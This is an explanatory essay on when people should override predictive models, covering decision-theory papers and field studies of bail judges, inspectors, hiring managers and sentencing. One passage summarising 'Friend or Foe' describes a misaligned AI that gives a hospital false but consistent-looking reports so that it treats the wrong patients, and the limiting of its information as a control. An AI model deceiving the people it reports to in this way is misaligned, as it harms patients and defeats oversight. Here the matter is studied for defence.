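Correcting the target works best when people can state the goal and it stays the same from case to case. If missing a pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm for every patient, software can apply that ratio more consistently than a series of busy doctors. It can also account more consistently for something important that the original target left out, if the records can predict it, such as untreated illness in patients with several diagnoses and few appointments.

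Goals that vary between cases are harder to build in. For a patient who would suffer badly from unnecessary treatment, a missed case might be only 19 times as bad as a false alarm, which raises the threshold to 5%. If the doctor can state that ratio, the software can use it at once, provided the training hasn't already accounted for it. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) builds such differences into training, by giving each example its own weight or by having the model predict how strongly the case favours one decision over the other. Someone then has to put a figure on every past case. When people can recognise a good outcome but can't put it into figures, and their past decisions don't follow a clear pattern either, an override may be the only way to use what they know. It may also be the only way to use unrecorded information about a case.

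Most decisions involve some of each, so an organisation may want to correct the target and still allow overrides, which should then become rarer. In the earlier example, the omitted payoff and the doctor's errors both had a standard deviation of 10, so the doctor counted half of each impression. Suppose a new label captures half of the variance of the omitted payoff and the doctor judges the rest with the same errors. The doctor should then count only a third of each impression, and at a lead of 2 should override only for an impression above 6 instead of 4. The value of the right to override falls from 1.93 to 0.82 per case. Doctors need to know what the new score includes, or they will keep giving extra points for untreated illness that the model has already counted.

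A corrected target is still a proxy. The number of chronic conditions depends on who gets a diagnosis, experts can agree on a wrong answer, and the ratio of 99 to 1 is somebody's estimate. But a doctor's impression of need is also an estimate, so the choice between them should depend on which has the smaller errors. It should also take into account that a mistaken override affects one patient, while a mistake in the label affects everyone with similar records and won't show up in accuracy figures. After changing a label, an organisation should therefore look for gaps between the new proxy and the goal, just as it did with the old one. It can start with any kind of patient for whom doctors keep overriding the new model.

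## Dividing prediction, judgement and the final say

Deciding whom to treat for pneumonia requires predicting each patient's risk and judging how bad each kind of mistake would be. An organisation can give these jobs to different people or machines. It must also decide who has the final say when a person and a model disagree.

### What a prediction is worth without judgement

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) describes someone choosing an action without knowing which state of the world holds. Prediction means working out which state is likely, and judgement means working out what each action would be worth in that state. Standard decision theory takes those values as given, but in the paper it takes time and effort to discover them. For example, a bank can use a model to predict whether a card payment is fraudulent, but it also needs to know how bad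 it is to refuse an honest customer compared with paying a thief.

Suppose there are two equally likely states. A safe action yields 0. A risky action yields either +3 or −3 with equal chance, independently for each state, and nobody knows which until someone works it out. A perfect prediction of the state has no value on its own, because the risky action still yields 0 on average in either state.

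Now suppose someone works out both payoffs but has no prediction. There is a ¼ chance that the risky action pays +3 in both states, in which case they take it. If it pays +3 in one state and −3 in the other, it averages 0 and they gain nothing from it. Judgement alone is therefore worth ¼ × 3 = 0.75. Someone with both a prediction and judgement knows what the risky action will pay this time. Half the time it is +3, so the two together are worth 1.5, twice the sum of their separate values.

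Prediction also increases the return on the same amount of judgement. Without a prediction, judging one of the states yields 0.75, and judging the second adds nothing. With a prediction, the person can judge the state that will occur, and judging that one state yields 1.5.

These figures hold only if judgement is always right. If the person gets the sign of the payoff right only 70% of the time, the risky actions they approve have an average payoff of 1.2, and the value of prediction and judgement together falls from 1.5 to 0.6.

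Prediction and judgement are usually complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable, but very quick judgement can partly replace prediction. In the theory, each judgement delays the decision, and the delay takes away a share of the decision's return. The table shows the effect when the safe action returns 4 and the risky one returns 6 or 0.

| Share lost to each judgement | Best result without prediction | Best result with prediction | Value of prediction |
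| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 4.00 | 4.25 | 0.25 |
| 7% | 4.02 | 4.65 | 0.63 |
| 0% | 4.50 | 5.00 | 0.50 |

When judgement is slow, making it quicker makes prediction more useful, because people wouldn't bother to exercise judgement without a prediction. Once judgement is quick enough for people to work through both possible states in advance, predicting which one will occur is less useful to them.

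### When there are many kinds of case

Real decisions involve many possible states. In some common states, people already know the best action, so software can predict the state and act by itself. In others, the model can identify the state but nobody has worked out what to do, so a person has to judge the case when it comes up. The model can't distinguish the remaining states, so the best choice in those is a default that does reasonably well on average.

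Because software can also apply a default, Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the most complex cases may be easier to automate than moderately unusual ones, contrary to the common view that complexity favours people. Better prediction lets the model identify more states, which gives people more judgements to make. Writing those judgements into software removes that work, so the overall effect on people's jobs is unclear.

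The suggestion about defaults assumes that nobody can find out more about a puzzling case. In the care programme, a nurse could phone the patients with the fewest records. Sending them all a standard letter would be efficient only if the calls rarely revealed anything useful.

### Which kind of judgement gains from prediction

In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) show that better prediction makes some human skills more valuable and others less. Suppose a bank earns 3 on a loan if the borrower repays and loses 5 if not, and both outcomes are equally likely. The loan loses 1 on average, so without a forecast the bank refuses it. Some repaid loans also have a hidden benefit worth 4, such as further business, and others have a hidden cost of 4, such as damage to the bank's reputation.

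Without a forecast, the bank refuses the loan by default. If a loan officer spots a hidden benefit, the loan's average value rises to 1 and the bank should lend, but spotting a hidden cost changes nothing. With a reliable forecast that the borrower will repay, the bank lends by default. Spotting a cost then saves the bank from a loan worth −1, and spotting a benefit changes nothing. Better prediction raises the value of an officer who is equally good at spotting both only if the possible loss is more than twice the possible gain, which isn't the case here.

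An organisation that uses a good model to recommend action should therefore look for reviewers who notice hidden harms. In the theory, hidden benefits and costs arise only in the good state, so reviewers have nothing to find when the model forecasts the bad one. But in the hospital, many patients who deserved an override had low scores, and a reviewer who looked only for reasons to refuse high-scoring patients would have missed them.

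The 2018 model also explains why people may leave a decision to a machine even when their own input would improve it. Suppose a doctor who checks ten files a day catches 80% of the mistakes in them, while one who checks twenty catches only 50%. Ten of the day's files each contain a mistake that would lose 10 points, and another ten each contain one that would lose 2. Checking only the first ten saves 80 points and checking all twenty saves 60, so the doctor should let the machine decide the other ten, although checking any one of them could catch a mistake. The doctor still has formal authority over those cases, but the machine has what Agrawal and colleagues call real authority. When nobody overrides a recommendation, it may therefore be because nobody considered it.

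If high-stakes cases become more common, the doctor should focus on fewer kinds of case and leave more kinds to the model. This is another way complexity can increase the model's share of decisions.

### Better tools and full automation

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, extend the theory to tools that help with the work itself, such as design software and generative AI. A worker improves something in rounds. In each round they spot a possible improvement with probability γ, and they stop when they can't find one. The paper calls this skill *opportunity judgement*, and calls knowing which action suits a given situation *payoff judgement*. If each improvement is worth M after subtracting the effort it takes, the whole process is worth

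γM / (1 − γ)

Suppose a tool raises M from 1 to 1.5. Someone who spots an improvement half the time gains 0.5 from it, while someone who spots an improvement 80% of the time gains 2, because they have many more uses for the tool.

The effect on payoff judgement is less certain, because people put in less effort when they have a tool. A doctor who knows the right treatment for every diagnosis benefits greatly from a tool that makes diagnoses more accurate. But if the doctor puts in so much less effort that the final diagnoses become less accurate, knowledge of treatments becomes less useful, even though the tool saves effort.

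Full automation requires someone to fix the judgement in advance, and fixed judgement adapts poorly to unexpected cases. If an automated system spots improvements 60% of the time and a person does so 80% of the time, the system must earn about 2.7 times as much from each improvement to match the person. The 2025 paper concludes that better tools can make full automation less attractive because they help people with flexible judgement achieve more. However, the argument holds the automated system's performance fixed while the tools improve. An advance that helped both could make full automation more or less attractive.

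The paper also covers teams in which one member is better at spotting opportunities and another at judging payoffs. If the first controls the work and consults the second only about successes, the team spends less time talking. But the person in control then has to spend time on a consultation after each success, which gives them less reason to try hard.

### Who should have the final say

Effort is also central to the model in Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. An organisation can give the final say to an employee or to an AI system. With probability E, the AI finds out what the options are worth and picks the organisation's best one, worth 1. With probability e, which depends on effort, the employee finds out and picks a personal favourite, worth α to the organisation. Whichever has the final say uses the other's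 suggestion when it has found nothing itself. The organisation's average result is

AI has the final say: E + (1 − E)eα

employee has the final say: eα + (1 − e)E

If effort were the same in both cases, the first would always be at least as good, by eE(1 − α). But people try harder when their work is more likely to determine the outcome. Write e_H for the employee's chance of success when they have the final say and e_AI for their chance when the AI has it. If α is greater than E, the AI should have the final say only when

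(1 − E) / (1 − E/α) ≥ e_H / e_AI

(If α is no greater than E, the AI should always have it.)

For example, suppose E is 0.5 and the employee succeeds 75% of the time when in charge but 50% otherwise. If the employee's favourite option is worth α = 0.9 to the organisation, letting the employee decide yields 0.80 and letting the AI decide yields 0.73. If α is 0.6, letting the AI decide is better, at 0.65 compared with 0.58, because the employee's bias matters more than the lost effort. The two arrangements are equally good when α is 0.75.

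A model that optimises a proxy may not choose the organisation's best option, so it doesn't fit this picture well. Athey and colleagues also consider an AI that sometimes recommends something worse. If its choices are worth c on average, the advantage of giving it the final say, with effort held fixed, becomes eE(c − α). So, apart from the effect on effort, the final say should go to whichever party's choice is closer to the true goal when both have found an option. There can be a case for letting a doctor who knows the goal well decide, even when the model finds an answer more often.

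A more accurate AI can make the organisation worse off. Suppose the AI has the final say and succeeds with probability E, while the employee wants exactly what the organisation wants and succeeds with probability 1 − E. The average result is then E + (1 − E)². This is 1 with no AI, 0.75 with an AI that succeeds half the time, and 1 with a perfect AI. The result drops in the middle case because the employee also fails half the time, so in a quarter of cases neither finds a good option.

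That example is extreme, since the unaided employee never fails. If the employee would succeed only 60% of the time alone, and effort falls in the same proportion as before, an AI that succeeds half the time raises the overall success rate from 60% to 65%. An AI that succeeds one time in six still lowers it, to 58%. With this pattern of effort, improving the AI can lower that rate only if the unaided employee would succeed more than half the time.

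An organisation might want an AI whose advice its staff dislike, so that they have a reason to do their own research. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) gives the example of managers who prefer to hire people like themselves. An AI that learned from their past decisions would probably recommend the people they already favour. An unbiased AI would give them a reason to read every application, though partly to find arguments for their favourites. Letting the AI overrule them would reduce the bias but also remove much of their reason to read the applications. Extra effort is only useful if the person making it broadly shares the organisation's goal. The theory leaves out bonuses and spot checks, which may be better ways to keep people alert than a deliberately worse AI.

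### Delegating to a system with different aims

An organisation may sensibly delegate to a system whose aims differ from its own if the system is competent enough. In the earlier box example Alice did better by deciding for herself, but *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* gives another in which she should let Bob decide. A box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, each equally likely. The average is −$12.50, so Alice would leave it shut if she decided alone. Bob has seen one of the three amounts that aren't in the box, but he cares about the square root of the amount won or lost, so he gives the $400 loss too little weight.

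If Bob has ruled out the loss, he opens the box, and Alice gains $116.67 on average. If he has ruled out the $25, he also opens it, even though Alice then loses $25 on average. Otherwise he leaves it shut. Overall, his help is worth $22.92 to Alice, compared with $29.17 if he shared her aims. The paper adds a $50 fee for Bob and still favours delegation, but on these payoffs Alice should pay no more than $22.92.

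Trusting Bob with every decision would require much more. The paper proves that, between any two options, he would have to prefer the one Alice would prefer if she knew exactly what he believed and wanted. Delegating a narrower set of decisions requires less agreement. Suppose Bob forecasts too timidly, giving a 60% chance of rain when rain is certain and 40% when it is certain to stay dry. Alice, who would otherwise put the chance at 50%, can safely let him decide whether to take a simple bet on rain. He will refuse some bets that she would take if she knew how to read his forecasts, but he will never do worse than she would alone.

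A system may also reach cases that a person can't. In another of the paper's examples, Alice faces one of three boxes at random, and her average result is 0.67. Bob has the same beliefs and aims but might also face either of two better boxes, so his average is 1.90. Greater reach can also do harm if it brings the system into situations with worse options.

Often nobody knows whether a system's aims match the organisation's. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, suggest limiting the information the system receives. Suppose a hospital knows that 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The hospital gives an AI an extra fact about each patient, which divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how many in each group need treatment.

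At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients in need, the AI reports this, and the hospital gains 0.4 per patient. At worst, the AI falsely reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. This matches the known overall figure of 40%, so checking the report against existing data won't show that it's false. The hospital treats everyone in the larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

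Less information limits the damage. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the extra fact picks out only 10% of all patients. A hostile AI could get the hospital to make the wrong decision about that 10%, but not about the other 90%. The hospital would treat the 90% only if at least half of them needed it. That would be at least 45% of all patients, and the hospital knows that only 30% need treatment. The most the hospital can gain or lose is now 0.1 per patient.

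When fewer than a third of patients are in need, each extra point of possible gain comes with an equal possible loss. The hospital should then provide enough information to identify everyone in need if the AI is more likely than not to share its aims, and none otherwise. When 40% are in need, providing only some information can be better. A fact that picks out just under 20% of patients limits both gain and loss to about 0.2. More information can add another 0.2 to the gain but 0.4 to the loss, which is worthwhile only if the AI is less than one-third likely to be hostile.

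Fudenberg and Liang assume that a misaligned AI knows the truth and does as much harm as it can. A model that predicts medical cost does neither, so a hospital using one can be less cautious. But limiting the share of patients whose treatment a system can change also limits the harm from unintended errors.

The people who supply information to a model may have their own aims too. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) shows why occasional human discretion can then do better than a fixed rule. Suppose a lender can lend any amount from 0 to 1. It asks applicants whether their prospects are good, and every applicant wants the largest loan. If a fixed rule lends more to those who answer "good", everyone will say "good". The lender can avoid this by making the two answers equally attractive, but then applicants may as well answer at random. A fully automated lender therefore can't guarantee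 a better result than it would get without asking.

Now suppose the rule decides half the applications, lending 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad". A loan officer decides the rest, lending whatever seems sensible given the answer, and applicants don't know in advance who will decide. If some applicants give each answer, the two answers must be equally attractive. The rule lends one unit more for "good", so the officer must lend one unit more for "bad". The officer will do that only if everyone with good prospects answers "bad" and everyone else answers "good". The officer can then work out every applicant's prospects, even though all the answers are false.

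This even split is the simplest example. Under fairly general assumptions, Iakovlev finds that the best arrangement leaves most decisions to the rule and rarely uses discretion. The guarantee does not cover the case where every applicant gives the same answer, which none of these arrangements can prevent, and real applicants may never settle on answers with reversed meanings. Still, the example shows that a person can improve the information a model receives without being the better judge of individual cases. Comparing the person's accuracy with the model's would not measure that benefit.

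### Comparing four arrangements

An organisation can let the model decide everything, or let a person decide everything with the model's advice. It can also split the cases between them, or have a person set the payoffs and let the model apply them. A variation on the first example shows the advantages and drawbacks of each arrangement.

Suppose a model predicts the state perfectly in 1,000 cases, and the risky action again yields +3 or −3 points. Of these, 800 are routine and fall into 80 kinds of ten cases each, with the same payoff for every case of a kind. The other 200 are unusual, and each needs its own judgement. The model's proxy gets the sign of the payoff right in 80% of routine cases but only half of the unusual ones. A person gets it right 90% of the time in both, but each judgement deducts 0.5 points.

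| Arrangement | Value of the decisions | Cost of judgement | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model decides | 720 | 0 | 720 |
| Person decides with advice | 1,200 | 500 | 700 |
| Cases are split | 960 | 100 | 860 |
| Person sets the payoffs | 960 | 40 | 920 |

The person makes the best decisions, but judging every case takes more time than the improvement is worth. If the cases are split, the person judges only those where the proxy is no better than chance. Having the person set the payoffs works better still, because they judge each kind of routine case once instead of ten times. The organisation can also combine these two approaches, with the person setting payoffs for the routine cases and deciding the unusual ones, which gives a net value of 1,060.

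The ranking of these arrangements depends on how many cases are unusual. Having a person decide everything beats leaving everything to the model if more than about 22% of cases are unusual. Above about 39%, it also beats having the person only set the payoffs. Splitting requires the software to recognise unusual cases. If it classed half of them as routine, the net value of splitting would fall from 860 to 790. Such errors are a serious problem in the care programme, where untreated patients can look healthy in their records.

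People set the payoffs without using information about individual cases, so someone must still be able to step in when a case has an unusual fact that matters, such as the professor's broken leg. But when people's motives are in doubt, written payoffs are easier to scrutinise than case-by-case decisions. Colleagues can challenge a ratio of 99 to 1 before it affects any patient, while a private preference behind a single override is much harder to see.

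## What happened when people overrode models

Field researchers have studied overrides by bail judges, restaurant inspectors, hiring managers, sentencing judges and child-protection workers. In most of these studies, people who departed from the model's advice got worse results on the measured outcome. Whether that counts against them depends on what they were trying to achieve. The measured outcome was much closer to the true goal in some of these jobs than in others.

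### Experts against formulas

The field studies follow decades of comparisons in which experts and formulas judged the same cases separately. Meehl reviewed the early comparisons in 1954 and found that the formulas had done better. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that formulas usually matched or beat the experts. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues note in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* that researchers have reported similar results in many fields, from diagnosing illness to predicting reoffending.

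All these studies measured how well experts and formulas predicted a recorded outcome, such as a rearrest or a confirmed diagnosis, so an expert got no credit for understanding the purpose of the decision better than the formula's designers did.

The contests also didn't test overrides. Someone who can see the formula's answer can adopt it whenever they have nothing to add, so they ought to do at least as well as the formula. But in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) warn that a score may predict better than judges and still not improve their decisions, because judges can ignore it or depart from it in the wrong cases.

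A 2018 study led by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg examined bail judges who worked without a model's advice. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48% risk. The researchers trained a model to imitate the judges, and it did better at reducing crime than the judges did. The model followed the judges' usual policy without their case-by-case departures from it, so those departures probably did more harm than good.

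### Bail judges

The most thorough study of overrides, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), also concerns bail. It covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's tool adds up points for facts such as a defendant's age at first arrest and number of earlier convictions. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for new arrests, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else.

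Judges overrode 18% of the tool's recommendations. They issued a harsher decision in 12% of the cases where the tool recommended release, and a more lenient one in 54% of the cases where it recommended detention. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The report contained the scores and some case information the tool did not use, such as the defendant's address, the details of the charge and any aggravating factors a pretrial officer had noted.

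A judge might override the tool simply from a wish to release more people than its designers would. This is a difference in values, so the researchers removed it by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. Their measure was

judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate

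where misconduct means a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends, and both rates cover only released defendants. A judge who agrees with the tool's ranking but draws the line elsewhere gets exactly zero.

Court records show how often the defendants a judge released misbehaved, but they can't show the same for the tool, because some of the people it would have released were in jail. This problem, called selective labels, is severe here. The share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from zero, if all the detained defendants would have misbehaved, to 98%, if all of them would have behaved well.

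The researchers narrowed this range by using the court's rota. Defendants arrested at the same time and place get a judge more or less at random, so every judge sees a similar mix of people. Of the defendants the tool would release, one judge might release 80%, another 90% and another 98%. A judge who released them all would leave no outcomes missing and would have the same misconduct rate as the tool. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of these defendants the judge released, fitted a straight line, and extended it to 100%. This gave a misconduct rate of 13.8% for the people the tool would release. The same method gave 14.7% for all defendants. The researchers repeated it for other score thresholds to estimate the tool's misconduct rate across the whole range of judges' release rates.

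The method depends on extending the line correctly, but the extension is often short because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. As a check, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and used best-case and worst-case assumptions for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool.

The main estimate is that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, although this figure is much less certain.

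The misconduct rate among defendants whom judges released was 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% estimated for all defendants. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the rate, although it would have raised the number of offences and missed court dates. Of every 100 defendants, judges released 83, and about 13 of those misbehaved. If all 100 had gone free, about 15 would have. The other 17 would have added only one or two cases, so they were apparently safer than the people the judges released. The 14.7% estimate could be off by about two points either way, which is enough that the detained group could instead have been somewhat riskier. Even so, there is little sign that the judges were good at identifying dangerous defendants.

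### Could a wider goal excuse the judges?

The law in this city mostly rules out that defence. Bail judges may consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, and the court tells them they can't pursue other objectives. A judge who releases a father because his children need him may have a humane reason, but bail decisions aren't meant to serve that purpose. Under the law, most defendants should still go free, and the comparison accounts for this by holding each judge's release rate fixed.

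Angelova and colleagues also tested whether judges might have had other aims. To allow for judges who cared most about preventing serious crimes, even if more defendants missed court dates, the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. By this measure, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. The researchers also checked whether judges gave up some accuracy for racial fairness. They found that the judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to be fairer, with smaller differences between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. Finally, they looked separately at groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, in case judges were favouring one of them. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool.

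New arrests are still an imperfect proxy for new crimes, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, which don't depend on whom the police choose to arrest.

### What set the better judges apart

The researchers separated out the judges who had at least a 90% chance of being worse than the tool. These judges' misconduct rate was on average 3.5 points above the tool's, while the other judges' rate was 1.5 points below it.

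The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and at similar scores. The two groups didn't differ significantly in experience, sex, race or politics, or in whether they had a law degree or had worked as prosecutors. Only a background in police work predicted performance, with former police officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The difference seems to lie in how judges used case information. The researchers trained one model to imitate the better judges and another to imitate the worse ones, using only facts that the tool also had. The two models performed almost identically, and both were slightly worse than the tool. The worse judges did worse than the model that imitated them, but the better judges did better than theirs, so whatever else they took into account was helping them.

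Some of this appears in the written reports. The worse judges were more reluctant than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact does much to predict misconduct. They were also more willing to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose report listed an aggravating factor, although both predict misconduct.

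The judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant before them. Occasionally a judge heard the case of someone arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, which a different judge had usually granted. Over the four shifts after such a case, the worse judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. Release rates had recovered by the fourth shift, which suggests that the judges hadn't learned anything lasting about risk.

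In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones put less weight on race and more on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay. Their decisions were consistent with this. At the same risk score, they were 10 percentage points less likely to require money bail, 9 points more likely to impose conditions concerning drugs or alcohol, and 13 points more likely to order supervision. A defendant who gets treatment for addiction may turn up to court because of it. These judges may therefore have succeeded by preventing misconduct as well as by predicting who was likely to commit it, and the court should welcome both.

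Judges' performance was fairly stable. A judge who seemed one point worse than the tool in the first half of their cases was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second half. But even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to show which individuals beat the tool. The 10% figure is also uncertain, and the true share could be close to zero or above 20%. It would be easier to find out which facts the better judges use and add them to the tool, as Angelova and colleagues suggest, than to let only those judges override.

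Judges sometimes make fewer errors than a tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of risk scores in court, which covered 1,891 cases and tested a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, and their error rates didn't differ significantly from those of judges who decided without them. A further analysis found that the tool alone would have made more errors than the judges, mainly because it recommended cash bail too readily. The estimate that 90% of judges do worse therefore applies to one city and one tool.

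### Restaurant inspectors who cited other aims

Restaurant inspectors can more plausibly claim than bail judges that they override models to serve a wider goal. In early 2016, a large American city tried two models for deciding which restaurants to inspect first. Its 20 to 30 inspectors were supposed to visit every restaurant in their area twice a year but reached only about 40% of them. The head inspector's main aim was to catch the restaurants that posed the greatest risk to public health, and a secondary aim was to shorten inspectors' journeys.

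Glaeser and colleagues advised on the design. Each inspector first ranked restaurants in the order they planned to visit them. A simple model ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations, and a more complex one also used data from the review website Yelp. The city then combined the top choices from all three rankings into one randomly ordered list and asked inspectors to work down it. The city told them that its data team had added restaurants likely to have violations, but not that an algorithm had chosen them.

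A minor violation counted for 1 point and the most serious kind for 5. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points. The models' choices averaged about 5 points more, and the simple model did nearly as well as the complex one. But inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had put in their top 20, and fewer than 30% of those that only one of the models had put there.

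When the city asked inspectors why they overrode the models, they most often cited distance. They said that the lists ignored geography and that they had tried to visit nearby restaurants likely to have violations. But the researchers found that a restaurant on a model's list was often closer to the inspector than the one they visited next. The overrides didn't clearly serve other sensible aims either. The restaurants that inspectors visited had gone only slightly longer without an inspection than those they skipped, 181 days compared with 172. The inspectors' own choices also didn't have more of the most serious violations or, as far as Yelp reviews could show, more customers.

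In the published version of the study, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2023) judge the inspectors slightly more favourably. They conclude that inspectors departed from the recommendations partly to pursue other objectives, but did not substantially improve on the recommendations overall.

Old rules of thumb may explain some of the inspectors' choices. People involved in the pilot said that inspectors expected trouble from chains, seafood restaurants and older, cheaper places. The restaurants that inspectors ranked highly had been in business for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the two models' choices. The inspectors understood the goal but were worse than the models at predicting where they would find violations.

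The evidence has some weaknesses. Inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, and nobody knows how clean the others were. Past violations may also partly reflect how strict the last inspector was. A count of violations also leaves out some of what matters to health. In interviews with other cities' departments, one manager compared a small restaurant that sells 400 hamburgers a day with a fast-food branch that sells 4,000. Food may sit out all day in the small restaurant but only for 15 or 20 minutes in the busy one, so the same temperature fault is more dangerous in the small one. An inspector who understands this could improve on the model in ways the study would have missed, but there is no sign in the pilot that many did.

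### Managers who hired against the test

Hiring managers often say they can see qualities in an applicant that a test doesn't measure. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, examined this claim at 15 firms that hire for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and encouraged managers to use it but let them overrule it. The proxy was how long a worker stayed. Turnover was expensive because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training.

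Firms adopted the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Using the test increased the time workers stayed by about 25%.

Hoffman and colleagues measured overrides by counting the pairs of applicants in which a manager hired the one with the worse colour and passed over the one with the better colour. They divided this count by the highest count the manager could have produced to get an exception rate. Suppose ten green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs. A manager who hires both yellows passes over ten greens for each, which makes 20 pairs, the maximum. A manager who hires one yellow and one green passes over nine greens, which makes 9 pairs and an exception rate of 9/20, or 45%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

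The managers who made the most exceptions hired workers who left sooner, even in comparisons between managers with similar applicants. If these managers had made exceptions mainly because they had better information, they should have made the best hires, so the result suggests that bias or mistakes drove many of the exceptions. Some exceptions may still have been good, so a firm that banned them all might lose some good workers.

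The managers could object that they wanted productive workers, not just ones who would stay. The researchers had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and found no evidence that exceptions raised it. Each worker did essentially one task alone, so there were few other qualities, such as teamwork, for the proxy to omit. A more serious objection is that the researchers couldn't see job offers. If a green applicant turned down the job and the manager then hired a yellow one, it would look like an exception. They tried to limit this problem by comparing similar groups of applicants, but they would have needed a record of offers to remove it.

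Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020) reports an experiment in which the algorithm overrode people. A large company trained a model on past applications for software engineering jobs to predict who would pass its interviews. The model then overrode experienced screeners' decisions at random, so some applicants the screeners would have rejected got interviews.

Applicants whom only the model had chosen were 14% more likely to pass the interview and receive an offer than applicants whom both the model and the screeners had chosen. The interviewers didn't know who had selected each applicant. The applicants whom only the model had chosen were also 18% more likely to accept an offer, and once hired they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The model had never trained on productivity, so its proxy seems to have been a good guide to what the company wanted.

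Cowgill looked for a group of applicants that people could judge better than the model could, and found none. The model did better even on leadership and cultural fit, which many people would expect a human to judge better. However, the screeners and the model worked from the same résumés, so we can't learn much from the experiment about a manager who has met the applicant and may know things the model doesn't.

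### Leniency towards young offenders

Overrides in sentencing are much harder to call mistakes. *Breaking open the “black box”* (Sawyer, 2018) asks the reader to imagine sentencing a 19-year-old woman whose friends had drawn her into stealing a car. Her age is a reason for leniency, because her brain is still developing and friends influence her more than they would an older person. But young people reoffend more often, so her age raises her risk score. A judge could fully accept the forecast and still think she deserves a shorter sentence.

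According to the law review article *Judging Risk*, Virginia was the first state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines, so that the lowest-risk drug and property offenders could receive alternatives to the usual sentences. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that Virginia's judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

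In the 2019 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac attribute part of the disappointing result to judges being lenient with young defendants despite their high risk. This leniency reduced the effect of the scores but didn't eliminate it. The Washington Informer, citing the same research, reported that after the state adopted the scores, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences grew 12% longer relative to those of older defendants.

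Judges may have departed from the score in sentencing because they were pursuing a different goal. According to the bail study, judges may pursue several objectives at once when they pass sentence, whereas the bail judges had only one. Youth has long been a recognised reason for a lighter sentence, so judges who depart from the score for young people may be applying knowledge of the goal that the score leaves out.

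The pattern alone can't prove that this was the judges' reason. Some may have thought, wrongly, that a young defendant was unlikely to reoffend. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need judges to write down a forecast before choosing the sentence. If a judge forecasts a high risk and still gives a short sentence, the judge is pursuing another aim. A low forecast would show that the judge disagrees with the model about the risk itself.

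Judges in the Virginia study also used the discretion that let them spare young defendants in ways that are harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judges were more lenient than the recommendations towards defendants who were married or had jobs, and harsher towards Black defendants. A job might bear on rehabilitation, but no legitimate aim of sentencing justifies a longer sentence for being Black.

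Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. This is close to what the legislature wanted, so judges who departed from the recommendations may have put their own view of justice ahead of the state's. Stevenson and Doleac assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had spotted dangers that weren't in the records, following the scores would have led to more reoffending than they estimated.

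### Overrides that caught errors

The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection, where the people deciding whether to investigate a report may have heard details from the caller that the model lacks. In the 2022 version of their bail paper, Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova of a child-maltreatment hotline where a miscalculation made some of the risk scores wrong. Workers were more likely to override these scores than correct ones, so they can't simply have been following the scores or overriding them at random.

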